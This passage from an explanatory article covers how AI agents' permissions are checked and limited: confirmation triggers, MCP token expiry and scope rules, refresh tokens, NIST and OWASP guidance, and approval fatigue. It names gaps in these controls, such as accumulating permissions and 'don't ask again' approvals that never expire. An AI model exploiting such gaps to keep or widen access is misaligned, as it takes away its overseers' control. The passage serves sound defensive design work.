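Users could also write their own rules about which actions need a check. But permissions set in advance may not suit a later situation, according to research cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

The three triggers work well together. The accounts agent could ask an employee to confirm any change in a supplier's bank details and any payment above a set amount. A timer would cover whatever those two checks missed, such as a supplier that has closed without telling anyone.

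### Current guidance on expiry and scope

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens to limit the damage if one leaks, but sets no specific lifetime. It is stricter about scope. An MCP server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it, and must not pass a client's token on to another service.

A user's approval can outlast a short-lived token because many programs also hold a *refresh token*, which they exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. If a program automatically renews a ten-minute token for a year, the approval lasts a year, even though nobody has reconsidered it. Renewals are still useful because the issuer can refuse the next one, as with a lease. For programs that can't store a secret of their own securely, such as desktop apps, the standard requires the issuer to replace the refresh token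 regularly, which makes a stolen copy less useful.

The July 2026 version of the standard also tells clients to keep the permissions they have already requested when they ask for more, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP. This prevents a long task from losing access halfway through, but permissions can accumulate, whereas PORTICO removes each one when the agent no longer needs it.

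The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still deciding what to recommend. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to revoke agents' keys and how to limit an agent's access when nobody can fully predict what it will need. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a later blog post that draws on the replies, advises giving short-lived agents equally short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials. It also warns against relying too heavily on human approval. Attackers already exploit approval fatigue by sending people login requests until they accept one, and an agent that asks too often may teach its users to give in the same way.

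In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a top ten for agents (OWASP, 2025). One entry covers the abuse of identity and privileges. *OWASP ASI03*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists effective defences that include limiting credentials to one task and a fixed time, and authorising each action. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* proposes a similar arrangement, in which credentials expire when the task ends and humans approve only the decisions that warrant it.

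None of this gives agents an equivalent of the 47-day limit on certificates. A single limit would suit agents badly, because the right lifetime ranges from a fraction of a second for a ticket price to several years for permission to run a harmless command. The MCP rules govern the tokens that a client presents to a server, so they don't cover the "don't ask again" approvals that a coding agent saves on a user's machine. Those approvals often never expire, and even a long maximum lifetime would eventually remove forgotten ones.
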